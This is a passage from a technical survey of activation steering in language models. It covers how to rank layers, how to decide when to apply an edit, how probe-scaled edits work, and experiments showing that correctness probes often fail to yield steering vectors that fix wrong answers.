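Researchers can also reduce the search by ranking layers before steering anything. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, project the activations that they used to build a difference-of-means vector onto that vector, and measure how well the two groups separate:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

A d′ of 3 means the group averages are three typical standard deviations apart. The calculation uses the training labels but no validation or test labels, and needs no extra runs of the model.

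The experiments covered five behaviours on three models, with 300 training, 50 validation and 50 test questions for each behaviour. A full search tried 110 combinations of 22 layers and five strengths. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ required five combinations and recovered a median of 83% of the full search's improvement. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ required 15 and recovered 97%. The strength was always chosen on the validation questions, and the test questions were used only for the final score.

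The medians don't show some failures. For hallucination in Gemma, the top three layers gave a score of 76%, compared with 96% for the full search. For sycophancy in Llama, the chosen setting lowered the score from 86% to 82%, a difference of only two answers out of 50. When Hundia and colleagues built vectors from free-text answers instead, the top three layers still recovered a median of 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens the activations came from.

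A high d′ shows that the training groups are far apart at a layer, but not that they differ in the intended way. If successes and failures also differ in class or answer letter, that can raise d′ too. Nor does d′ determine how strong the edit should be. Researchers can choose the strength without answer labels by limiting how much the edit disturbs the model on neutral text, but Hundia and colleagues used 50 labelled validation questions.

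## Deciding when to apply an edit without knowing the answer

Even with a well-chosen layer and strength, a fixed edit applied to every input usually makes some right answers wrong. Applying the edit only to the model's mistakes would prevent this, but identifying them this way requires the answer key, so a deployable edit needs another rule for selecting inputs.

### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Needed for each new input | Labels needed to build it |
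|---|---|---|
| Always on | Nothing | None |
| On for a task category | The input's category | Category labels, if a classifier assigns the category |
| On for known errors | The correct answer, or a verdict on the model's answer | None |
| On when a probe predicts an error | The model's activations | Gold labels of training items |
| On for prompts similar to a reference set | The prompt's activation | Any labels used to select the reference set |

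If a category reveals the answer, using it to decide when to apply an edit relies on an oracle as much as using a list of known errors does. The category revealed the answer in Yuan and Vlachos's perfect result.

If the category is visible in the prompt and doesn't determine the answer, the trigger is legitimate and can be very useful. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) amplifies a single feature to make a model refuse dangerous requests. The researchers compared amplifying it on every prompt with amplifying it only on prompts that a classifier marked as unsafe:

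| Edit | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Always on | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| On for prompts classified as unsafe | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

The trigger gave up about a quarter of the gain in refusals and avoided nearly all of the damage elsewhere.

A trigger that needs no gold labels at run time may still need many to build. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steer models that read images and text towards declining unanswerable questions. They multiply the edit by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the model's own features while it reads the question. They chose those features and calibrated the multiplier on a separate corpus that labels each question as answerable or unanswerable. The edit is still deployable because it needs these labels only during construction.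 A trigger's firing threshold, if it has one, is another setting to choose on the selection set.

### What a trigger gains and what it costs

Let m be the share of items on which the trigger fires, and let π be its precision, the share of those items that the unedited model gets wrong. Among the items on which it fires, let r be the repair rate and u the harm rate. The edit then repairs a share mπr of all items and breaks a share m(1 − π)u, so accuracy changes by

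net gain = m[πr − (1 − π)u]

*TTHE* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) derfirst derived this formula for edits to the program that controls an AI agent, but the argument applies equally to activations. The paper adds an error term for answers that change even though the trigger did not fire. For an activation edit, this term is zero if the model always produces the same output for the same input. If the model samples its words at random, two runs can differ on items the edit didn't touch, and that noise will appear in the measured gain.

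The net gain is zero when πr = (1 − π)u, which gives

break-even precision = u / (r + u)

Suppose the trigger fires on 20% of items, and the edit repairs 40% of the wrong answers it reaches and breaks 30% of the right ones:

| Precision | Repaired | Broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 8.0 points | 0 | +8.0 points |
| 0.60 | 4.8 points | 2.4 points | +2.4 points |
| 0.43 (break-even) | 3.4 points | 3.4 points | 0 |
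| 0.40 | 3.2 points | 3.6 points | −0.4 points |

In the yes/no example from the first section, the edit flipped every answer it was applied to, so r and u were both 1 and the break-even precision was 0.5.

Precision also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model gets 40% of items wrong, a probe that fires on 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones has a precision of 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 0.61. If the model gets only 10% wrong, the probe's precision falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21. With the repair and harm rates above, the same probe and edit would help the weaker model but hurt the stronger one.

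Some checks identify errors with perfect precision without using the gold answer. For instance, a program that fails a test given in the problem statement must be wrong. Nie and colleagues show that an edit applied only in such cases can't lower accuracy, because it never changes a right answer, and that its gain is mr. But they warn that most signs of error aren't conclusive. A database query that returns nothing, for example, may still be correct.

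### Random firing as the baseline

A trigger that fires at random has a precision equal to the model's error rate, e. If the repair and harm rates stay the same, an informed trigger that fires equally often does better by

m(π − e)(r + u)

This difference can be zero even when accuracy rises. Suppose the model in the example gets 60% of items wrong. A trigger with a precision of 0.6 still gains 2.4 points, but so does firing at random on 20% of the items. The edit helps on average in this case, and applying it everywhere would gain 12 points, so the 2.4-point gain is no evidence that the trigger is useful.

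Researchers should therefore compare a trigger with random firing at the same rate. They need to run both versions because comparing precision alone would miss any changes in r and u. For instance, the trigger might select mistakes that are unusually hard to repair.

A trigger's firing rate can reveal a problem. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a correctness probe predicted an error at over 93% of intermediate tokens, so a trigger with the natural threshold of 50% fired almost constantly.

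*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) uses a simple version of random firing for text generation, where each token independently receives the steering vector with probability p. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) used this as a control for several triggers that choose which tokens to steer. They kept the vector, layer and strength the same throughout, adjusted every trigger to steer the same share of tokens, and then checked the actual share on the evaluation prompts.

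Their two new triggers respond to how far the text is from the intended behaviour. One fires on the tokens whose activations are least aligned with the target direction, and the other also takes recent tokens into account. The researchers tested both on reducing toxicity and on producing fearful or sad text. When few tokens could be steered, both triggers changed the behaviour two to three times as much as random firing did. The advantage shrank as the share of steered tokens grew, because triggers that fire on almost every token fire on mostly the same ones.

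The new triggers also did less damage to fluency. With half the tokens steered towards less toxic text, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text) was 24.5 for the simpler trigger and 30.2 for random firing. It was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered. These results show that a trigger can find the tokens where steering is most effective, but not that it can find mistakes, because the experiments measured tone and fluency instead of correctness.

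Another good baseline is a weaker edit that is always on, since lowering the strength also reduces harm. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests this on trivia questions, trying to make three models say "unknown" instead of giving an uncertain wrong answer. The researchers set the strength of the always-on vector so that its side effects matched those of a vector triggered by a probe. The trigger helped in all three models, though only slightly in Gemma. With it, these abstentions rose by 29 percentage points in a Llama model, compared with 25 for the always-on vector. The increases were 25 and 12 points in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma. Even when the edit produces an abstention, the model still doesn't give the right answer.

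### A trigger that responds to the kind of prompt

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, show how much a trigger can matter without detecting any errors. They present a steering method called COBRAS, along with a trigger that also works with other methods. One of their tests uses contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, with a vector built from TruthfulQA. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

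| Edit | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| Always on | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| With the trigger | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |

The TruthfulQA score is the share of answers that grading models judged both true and informative. Steering on every input raised the score by 18 points but cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics by two thirds. Steering only when the trigger fired kept 15.6 of those points without the loss in mathematics accuracy.

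It works by measuring how close a new prompt is to the data behind the vector. Let ρ be the distance from the activation at the last prompt token to its 32nd nearest neighbour among stored activations of false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The trigger multiplies the edit by

g = 1 / (1 + (ρ / ρ_ref)^200)

The reference distance ρ_ref is the 98th percentile of the same measurement within the stored set. The exponent makes g almost an on/off switch. A prompt whose distance is 2% below ρ_ref receives 98% of the edit, and one 2% above it receives 2%.

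The stored activations come from false answers, but the researchers compute g before the model answers the new question, and the distance doesn't indicate whether that answer will be right. The trigger mostly separates prompts like those in TruthfulQA from other prompts. On GSM8K it turned the edit off, which restored the original accuracy but corrected almost none of the model's wrong answers.

Whether this trigger beats steering at random depends on the mix of questions. On an equal mix of TruthfulQA and GSM8K, always steering lowers the average score by about 7.5 points, and steering a random half of the questions would lower it by about 3.7. The trigger raises it by 7.9. But within TruthfulQA, steering a random 87% of the questions should match the trigger's 58.6%. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the trigger can distinguish between tasks, but no evidence that it can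 distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a task.

The trigger may also respond to the layout of the prompt. Dalili and colleagues designed a related trigger for COBRAS and report how much of the edit survived under it. In Llama, 85% survived on TruthfulQA, 50% on Natural Questions, 31% on TriviaQA, 7% on GSM8K and essentially none on MMLU. Natural Questions and TriviaQA used the same instructions as TruthfulQA, whereas GSM8K and MMLU used different formats with worked examples. The researchers acknowledge that the differences in survival reflect both the task and the format. Putting a mathematics problem into TruthfulQA's format would help to separate the two effects.

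The nearest-neighbour trigger is also sensitive to its threshold. With COBRAS, raising the percentile from 98 to 99.5 increased the TruthfulQA score from 65.5% to 69.2% but reduced GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. The researchers traced this to a calibration mismatch. The stored activations come from questions with answers attached, while the new activations come from prompts alone and lie further away. The median TruthfulQA prompt was at the 96th percentile and the median GSM8K prompt at the 99.2nd, so only a narrow range of thresholds separates them.

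### A good probe that makes a poor trigger

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) compared a probe trigger with one that fires at random. VERS is a fixed vector, added at paragraph breaks, that makes a reasoning model check its own work less often, which shortens its answers. This lowers accuracy on hard mathematics problems, possibly because some of the suppressed checks would have caught mistakes. Vitenko therefore trained a probe to predict when a useful check was about to start, and turned the vector off at those points.

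To label the training data, Vitenko stopped the model before and after each check and made it give an answer. A check counted as useful if the answer changed from wrong to right. Only 769 of 43,539 checks (1.8%) were useful, while 41.4% left a correct answer unchanged. In most of the others, the model's answer was wrong both before and after the check.

The probe had an AUC of 0.84 on held-out questions. With the threshold set to fire at 10% of paragraph breaks, it caught 36.6% of the breaks just before a useful check, compared with the 10% expected from random firing. Only about 0.5% of all paragraph breaks come just before a useful check, so the precision was roughly 2% (0.005 × 0.366 / 0.10).

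For the control, Vitenko turned the vector off at random points instead. Both versions switched it off for four paragraph breaks at a time and left about 28% of the breaks unsteered. On 400 hard problems with four attempts each, the results were:

| | Probe trigger | Random skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.75% | 87.75% |
| Tokens saved | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| Useful checks per solution | 0.48 | 0.24 |
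| Redundant checks per solution | 7.6 | 2.9 |

The difference in accuracy has a 95% interval from −2.7 to +0.6 percentage points, so the probe may still have a small benefit. It clearly reduced the token savings. The probe preserved twice as many useful checks but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones, because each time it fired, the model could begin a run of checking.

Doubling the useful checks did not raise accuracy, and two things may explain this. Vitenko notes that "useful" is only a proxy, since a model that misses one check may still reach the right answer another way. The trigger was also trained on unsteered solutions but had to work on steered ones, where it fired at 12.1% of the eligible breaks instead of 10%.

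This probe predicts useful checks, not wrong answers, so the result doesn't rule out a good trigger for detecting errors. It does show that an AUC well above chance is not enough to make a trigger good, especially when the events to detect are rare.

### Strength that varies with a probe's score

A trigger can either switch an edit on and off or vary its strength. *GAPS* (2026) describes earlier methods of both kinds, including a switch that compares the activation with a "condition direction" and an edit whose strength scales with a probe's output. Varying the strength avoids a sharp threshold, but false positives still occur, and they steer reasoning that was already correct.

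Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, use such a strength to steer mathematical reasoning one sentence at a time. For an activation h and a direction w, it is

strength = α · tanh(max(0, (μ₊ − w · h) / σ₊))

Here μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of w · h over training sentences that led to correct answers. An activation whose w · h is at or above μ₊ gets no push, and one far below it gets a push close to the maximum, α. The calculation needs no gold label at run time. To label the training sentences, the researchers continued each one several times and kept only those whose continuations were all right or all wrong.

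They found that with a difference of means as the direction, the edit was 39.4% as strong on correct reasoning as on wrong reasoning. They call this "false positive intervention" and reduce it by using a direction that also accounts for the variation within each group, as the best linear classifier does in the first section's two-number example.

The formula limits how far a better direction can reduce these false positives. If w · h follows a normal curve for correct sentences, half of them fall below their average and receive some push. The average push across all correct sentences is then about 0.28α. If wrong sentences have the same spread but average one standard deviation lower, they receive about 0.62α, and at two standard deviations lower, about 0.87α. Better separation therefore strengthens the push on wrong sentences without weakening the push on correct ones. Starting the push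 further below the average for correct sentences would spare more of them but miss more mistakes.

However, an unnecessary edit does not always make a right answer wrong. When Wang and colleagues used the difference of means in their full system, Qwen3-1.7B scored higher than without steering on all five tests, including 72.6% against 69.2% on MATH-500. This seems to contradict their argument that the method's false positives make it do more harm than good. The net-gain formula depends on how many right answers change, and many evidently did not.

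The system also has a trigger based on entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next words. When a sentence's average entropy is above the 80th percentile of the training data, the system discards the sentence and rewrites it with steering. High entropy seems to mark places where the outcome can still change. When the researchers restarted failed solutions from different points, at least one of several attempts reached the right answer in 58.3% of cases at high-entropy points and at most 12.3% at low-entropy points. Such a trigger may therefore raise the formula's repair rate even if it is no better at finding mistakes.

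Removing the entropy trigger, so that every sentence was eligible for steering, had mixed effects on accuracy. Scores fell by 1.1 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on one programming test, but rose by 0.4 on MATH-500 and 1.1 on a second programming test. The trigger's clearest benefit was reducing the number of generated tokens by about 56%.

When steering strength varies by input, the equivalent of random firing is to randomly shuffle the strengths across inputs. If accuracy stays the same, the probe's scores add nothing beyond the average amount of steering.

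Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, go further by calibrating both when to steer and how strongly, and by abstaining when no confident correction is possible. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes the rule behind their method, MERA. If a probe's predicted probability of error p(h) is above a limit c, the method adds the shortest vector v for which p(h + v) ≤ c. Otherwise it adds nothing. For a logistic probe with weights w and offset b, this vector is

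v = −[(w · h + b − ln(c / (1 − c))) / ‖w‖²] w

The push therefore grows with the predicted risk, so there is no need to choose its strength separately. The limit c still has to be set, and calibrating it for accuracy requires labelled examples.

In toxicity-reduction experiments, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* compared this rule with its own method, which multiplies the usual strength by a probe's output. Its method generally preserved more MMLU accuracy for the same reduction in toxicity, though the two were about equal in Gemma 2 2B. The comparison provides little evidence about which rule would correct more wrong answers.

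With a logistic probe, the rule guarantees that the predicted risk falls to c whenever the edit is applied, whether or not the answer improves, so a lower score from the same probe is not evidence that the edit fixed the answer. Nie and colleagues prove a related result for checks that fail only on wrong outputs. If an edit clears some of these failures, the gain in accuracy can be anywhere between zero and the share of items it cleared. An error probe also flags some right answers, so accuracy can fall even when an edit clears its warnings.

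## Whether directions fitted on held-out correctness labels fix errors

A researcher can take all of these precautions and still produce an edit that corrects no errors. *RealControlBench* (2026), for example, builds vectors for mathematical reasoning from 160 problems, chooses the layer and strength on 60 others, and runs the frozen edit once on 280 more and on two separate contests. This keeps the test labels out of the edit, but the vector also includes the difference between two models' writing, because the successful solutions come from GPT-5.1 and the contrasting ones come from the model being steered.

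Researchers have also looked for directions that represent correctness on medical questions and arithmetic puzzles. Probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance on both, but no fixed vector reliably corrected the wrong answers.

### Overthinking on medical questions

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The model answered each of 10,178 training questions ten times, with some randomness. Liu calls a wrong answer "overthinking" if it is longer than 200 tokens and the model answered the same question correctly in at least six of the ten attempts. Over 99% of wrong attempts are longer than 200 tokens, so the label in effect marks errors on questions the model usually gets right, whether or not it reasoned for too long. These errors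 made up 31% of the wrong attempts.

These errors seem like good candidates for steering because the model can evidently reach the right answer. Taking the most common of the ten answers corrects all of them by definition.

A linear probe on the last token of the finished response separated overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing "not overthinking" would score 66.7%, because Liu used equal numbers of three kinds of error. The probe recognised 34% of the overthinking errors and 90% of the others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates before rounding, was 62.3%. (The abstract wrongly gives 71.6% as the balanced accuracy.)

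This probe distinguishes one kind of error from another, which is of limited use for correcting either. A second probe distinguished overthinking errors from right answers to the same questions, and reached 81.5% accuracy. That signal is more relevant to steering, and Liu tried steering with it too.

### Twenty-nine ways of steering

Liu tested 29 combinations of vector, layer and strength on the 1,273 test questions, or on the 1,175 with valid probe outputs. Some vectors were differences of means for one kind of error. Others were probe weights, or the shared correctness direction, which is the average of the vectors for the three kinds of error. The table gives a selection:

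| Edit | Change in accuracy | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared correctness direction | −12.1 points | 28.2% | 33.7% |
| Vector for the kind of error | −0.2 | 32.0% | 17.4% |
| The same, at five layers | −1.6 | 35.5% | 22.2% |
| Vector from the end of the prompt | +1.6 | 34.7% | 16.4% |
| Overthinking probe, strength 1.5 | +1.5 | 36.0% | 15.8% |
| Overthinking probe, strength 3.0 | −3.8 | 33.7% | 22.4% |

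None of the 29 settings raised accuracy significantly, and the largest gain was 1.8 points. If 29 useless, independent settings changed as many answers as these typically did, the best would gain about 2.7 points by chance. Seven settings lowered accuracy significantly, although the abstract describes the effect of all 29 as roughly zero.

The lack of any gain, even when settings were compared on the test questions, is informative but doesn't rule out a small gain. For the vector matched to the kind of error, the 95% interval runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Liu argues that if the true effect were 2.5 points or more, the chance of seeing no sign of it in any setting would be below 10⁻¹⁵. That figure is far too low, because Liu estimates that each test had about a 20% chance of detecting such an effect. If the 29 tests were independent, they would all miss it with probability 0.8²⁹, or about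 0.15%. Because the tests share questions and use similar vectors, they are even more likely to all miss it.

The result held beyond one model and one subject. Nine settings in Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. On 300 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the vector that matched the kind of error had no net effect, and the shared direction lowered accuracy by 7.0 points.

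Some of the harm resembles the letter preferences described earlier. When Liu reran three conditions and saved the full text, 38% to 56% of answers changed, and one option came to make up 33% to 52% of all answers.

Liu also used a correctness probe to decide when to steer, on 300 questions where the unedited model scored 60.0%. Always steering lowered the score to 52.0%. Steering only when the probe put the chance of a correct answer below 50% gave 57.0%, and varying the strength with the probe's output gave 62.7%. This last version corrected 45 wrong answers but made 37 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.7 points with a standard error of about 3.0. Using the probe avoided most of the harm from steering, but the test was too small to show whether it improved on the unedited model. The probe was trained on finished responses and worked badly on unfinished ones. Even with a threshold of 30%,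 it triggered steering on 61% of tokens.

### A small non-linear edit

Liu's one significant gain came from an edit that isn't a fixed vector:

h' = h + f(h)

Here f is a small neural network that compresses the 4,096 numbers of an activation into 64 and expands them again, so it can push different activations in different directions. Liu trained it on activations from the training questions to move those from overthinking errors towards the average for right answers, and added a penalty for changing activations from right answers.

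On the 1,273 test questions, the network repaired 140 answers and broke 104, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). Liu treats this as a separate hypothesis and does not correct for the other 29 tests. That is defensible because the network is a different kind of method, but a strict correction for about 30 tests would require p below 0.0017. The unedited model's accuracy also varied between runs, from 64.0% to 67.4%, and reached 68.9% in a run that tokenised the prompt slightly differently. The edited model scored 69.7%. Repeating the edited and unedited runs with several random seeds would show whether the gain is real.

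The network halved the distance between the average overthinking activation and the average activation for right answers, but the gain was small. This suggests that making activations more like those for right answers does little to correct the answers.

### An arithmetic puzzle with exact labels

MedQA's labels show whether the final answer is right but not where the reasoning went wrong. Nwadike and colleagues designed a puzzle, ChainSearch, in which they can label every intermediate state exactly. The model must combine some of six numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425, multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, while multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75 solves the puzzle. The model writes out each step and can go back to an earlier state. One label records whether the target is still reachable without going back, and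 another records whether the final expression is right.

They trained a model with 3 million parameters from scratch, and it solved 71.1% of the test puzzles. They kept all puzzles with the same target in a single split, because such puzzles often have nearly the same solution. Probes predicted the final outcome better than chance early in the model's working, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The late figure is less impressive because the model has written most or all of its answer by then.

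The researchers built three kinds of direction. Two were the familiar ones, probe weights and differences of means. For the third, they froze the model and adjusted a vector v directly to make correct final expressions more probable:

v = the vector that minimises the average of −log P(correct expression | original working, h + v)

This comes closest to training a vector to fix errors. But the right expression is different for almost every puzzle, so one fixed vector can't specify it. The training also kept the model's original working, whereas in the steering tests the model generated new working with the vector applied.

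Nwadike and colleagues chose the settings on validation puzzles and tested 236 conditions on 256 or 512 held-out puzzles each. In the main comparison of edits to attention heads, no condition repaired more than five of 256 answers. One difference-of-means vector repaired five and broke four, and one directly optimised vector repaired five and broke three. Adding probe directions at all 22 heads repaired three and broke seven. Steering at more points in the working changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

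These tests could detect only fairly large effects. Repairing five answers and breaking three is a net gain of 0.8 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.4 to +2.9. Even an edit that broke nothing would have to repair six of the 256 answers to reach p < 0.05. The researchers planned to use all 16,114 test puzzles only if a smaller test looked promising, a rule that will usually miss a true gain of one point.

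The choice of strength may also have been poor. The reported comparison of strengths used 16 validation puzzles per setting. At 71% accuracy, fewer than five would be wrong before steering, which gives little basis for choosing a strength that repairs errors.

The model had only four layers, so the researchers could build directions throughout the network and control everything it had learned. But a small, specialised model may fail because it lacks the ability to find the solution, and then no vector could help. A larger model might have unused ability. Liu's result in an 8-billion-parameter model makes size alone an unlikely explanation for the failure, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

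### Reweighting the answers instead of editing the model

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, report much better results with held-out labels. CORAL doesn't edit any activations, although they describe it as steering.

The method runs the model once for each answer option, with the option attached to the question, and averages the activations over the option's tokens. A separate neural network serves as a non-linear probe. It predicts how far the model's probability for the option, p_j, is from the ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others:

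r_j = 1 − p_j if option j is right, and −p_j if it is wrong

The method then shifts the predictions so that they sum to zero across the options, and adds them to the model's probabilities:

p'_j ∝ max(p_j + γ · r̃_j, 0)

Here r̃_j is the shifted prediction and γ is the strength. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05, and the second option is correct. If the probe predicts corrections of −0.10, +0.12, −0.03 and +0.01, the new probabilities with γ = 1 are 0.35, 0.47, 0.12 and 0.06, so the combined system now picks the correct option.

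Miao and colleagues trained one probe on questions from CommonsenseQA and RACE, a reading test, and another on MMLU questions. They chose the layer and strength on validation data. The first three rows below come from tests that match the training data, and the rest from tests that the probe had not been trained on:

| Test | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 61.4% → 74.9% | 58.4% → 71.0% | 55.7% → 73.1% |
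| CommonsenseQA | 73.7% → 74.4% | 84.7% → 85.0% | 70.5% → 72.2% |
| MMLU | 61.3% → 64.2% | 73.2% → 74.2% | 50.8% → 54.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 61.9% → 73.5% | 64.3% → 74.4% | 54.2% → 63.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 50.4% → 63.2% | 49.8% → 65.4% | 48.0% → 62.8% |
| HellaSwag | 81.2% → 82.4% | 77.6% → 81.4% | 76.4% → 82.0% |
| Math-MC | 44.9% → 45.7% | 56.8% → 58.0% | 40.0% → 43.7% |

The researchers report an average relative gain of 14% on the last four tests, which is 7.6 percentage points. That is still a large improvement, and CORAL is deployable.

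CORAL uses a second predictor to overrule some of the model's choices, but it does not repair the model, whose computation and probabilities stay the same. It would not change the model's explanations or free-text replies. The second predictor takes the model's activations as input, so the result shows that they contain useful evidence about which option is right. But the activations also represent the option's text, and the predictor could learn that right options tend to have a certain length or style. Training the same predictor on another model's activations, or on the option texts without the questions, would help show how much of the gain depends on what this particular model has computed.

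Some of the gain may also come from correcting for how the tests score the model. In the usual templates of the test software Miao and colleagues used, the model answers MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a letter, and CORAL gained 0.3 to 3.1 points on these tests. For RACE, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, the software compares the probabilities of whole answer texts, which also depend on their length and wording, and CORAL gained 9.6 to 17.4 points. The software also compares whole texts for HellaSwag and Math-MC, but CORAL gained at most 5.6 points there, so the scoring method can't be the full explanation.

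The same paper includes edits that do change activations, and they didn't help. Steering with the 128 most promising features of a sparse autoencoder lowered accuracy by 0.12 points. The attention-head method from *Inference-Time Intervention* beat the unedited model in one of the 21 combinations of model and test, by 0.02 points.

### Writing a probe's answer back into the model

A probe's prediction can also determine the direction of an edit for each item. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests this on binding errors, where a model loses track of which items in a prompt belong together. The probe predicts the right candidate from the model's activations, and the edit pushes the model towards it. In four Pythia models, the edit corrected 24.5% to 59.3% of failed trials, compared with 7.3% to 13.6% for random vectors of the same size. In four other small models, an edit at a fixed place in the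 network corrected at most 18.9%. Choosing the place and strength separately for each model worked better.

This is evidence, though from one synthetic task, that a readable signal can sometimes be used to correct errors. Unlike in Liu's edit, the probe supplies a specific answer instead of a general direction from "wrong" to "right". As in CORAL, a second predictor chooses the answer, but here the edit feeds that answer back into the model's computation.

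The experiment also included an oracle version that pushed towards the correct candidate. It corrected nearly all errors in most models but only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. An edit can therefore fail because the probe chose the wrong target or because pushing at that location barely affects the output.

### Why the best probe can be a weak steering vector

The direction that best detects a property may not be the one that best changes it. In the first section's two-number example, the group averages are 1 standard deviation apart along the difference of means and 1.67 apart along the best classifier's weights. The classifier's weights separate the groups better because they use the second number to cancel noise, but this doesn't make the second number a cause of the difference between the groups.

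Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two in three models:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the difference of means, while a small λ gives a direction closer to the best linear classifier. They compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured by how much each edit changed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

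For truthfulness, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97. As steering vectors, they moved the score gap between the true answer and the best false one only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. Most of this is explained by a simple approximation, which assumes that only the part of the push along Δμ matters. The relative effect is then the cosine between w and Δμ times the extra strength that the fixed side effect allows. In Llama, this predicts 38% for the best probe, compared with a measured 21%. The approximation was poor for Gemma, where it predicted 33% and the measured figure was 64%.

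The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probes steered about as well as the difference of means, but only when the probe and the steering edit used different texts. When both used the same texts, a direction near the probe end had 22% to 54% of the effect.

Sadeghi and Becker measured changes in scores, not in the number of right answers, so their results show which vector shifts scores more but not which fixes more errors. A poor choice between probe weights and mean differences can't explain the other failures, because Liu and Nwadike and colleagues tried both.

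### Shared directions and variation within groups

Liu suggests that the direction separating right from wrong answers overlaps with directions the model needs for the task. As evidence, Liu reports that an average of 88% of each error vector's squared length lies along the direction shared by all three kinds of error. But all three vectors run from wrong answers to right ones, so a large overlap is expected and doesn't show that medical reasoning uses the shared direction. Liu also contrasts the error vectors with a refusal vector, which steered successfully and had over 99% of its squared length outside the shared direction. But almost any unrelated vector in 4,096 dimensions would have a similar percentage, whether or not it could steer anything.

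The effects of the edits are stronger evidence. Adding the shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, and removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered it by 3.6, so right answers evidently depend on something these edits disturb. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* reports that wrong and correct signs involve the same layers, in the same roles and with the same timing, and differ only in how much each layer contributes. This may explain why its edits to sign errors also affected correct answers.

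Variation within each group is a separate problem. Suppose a wrong answer's activation is the average for wrong answers plus a deviation e, and an edit adds the full difference Δ between the two averages. The activation moves closer to the average right answer only if

e · Δ < ‖Δ‖² / 2

If the deviations along Δ are normally distributed with a standard deviation of s times the length of Δ, the share of activations that moves closer is Φ(1/(2s)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Liu found that the spread within groups was two to four times the gap between their averages. For that range, the formula gives 55% to 60%, and the measured share was 58%. For the remaining activations, the average correction overshoots or points the wrong way.

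### Errors that build up during generation

A multi-step answer can go wrong at any point, but a fixed vector applies the same push throughout. In ChainSearch, the model wrote the result of a step correctly into the next state 95.2% of the time. If errors in this are independent, a five-step answer would contain at least one 22% of the time. Each error needs a different number to correct it, which a constant push towards "correct" doesn't provide.

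Different types of error may also need different interventions. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected error types absent from their training data, scoring above 0.91 on each. But no single intervention worked best for all types. The intervention that helped most with wrong units did more harm than good on percentages calculated from the wrong base. The samples for each type were small, and choosing the right intervention would require an error-type classifier, which the researchers did not have.

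Liu gives more direct evidence that the signal develops during generation. A probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy of 54.4% at the end of the prompt, barely above chance, and 62.3% at the end of the response. Liu suggests a larger increase, about 17 points instead of 8, by comparing the 54.4% with the ordinary accuracy at the end of the response, 71.6%.

In other tasks, a probe can predict failure before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports an AUC of 0.842 for programming problems after removing the linear effect of prompt length, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. The probe may be detecting how hard the problem is for the model, since there is no code yet that could contain a mistake. Making a hard problem's activation resemble an easy one's would not supply the missing solution. The researchers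 also wanted to estimate a direction from failed attempts to successful repairs, but they had too few successful repairs.

### Explanations the data cannot separate

Liu's results fit at least two accounts of the overthinking direction. It may merely overlap with directions that the model uses for medical reasoning, so that an edit disturbs both, or it may itself be a necessary part of correct reasoning. Removing it should do harm in either case, and Liu acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish the two accounts. An edit that changed the overthinking signal but left the rest of the reasoning intact would help, but the failure to find one needs explaining.

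The shift towards one answer option suggests that the main vectors may contain information about answer letters and endings, since Liu took them from the last token of a finished response, after the model had given its answer. Vectors from the end of the prompt avoid this problem and did no significant harm, but they didn't help either. The two sets of vectors also contain different information, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

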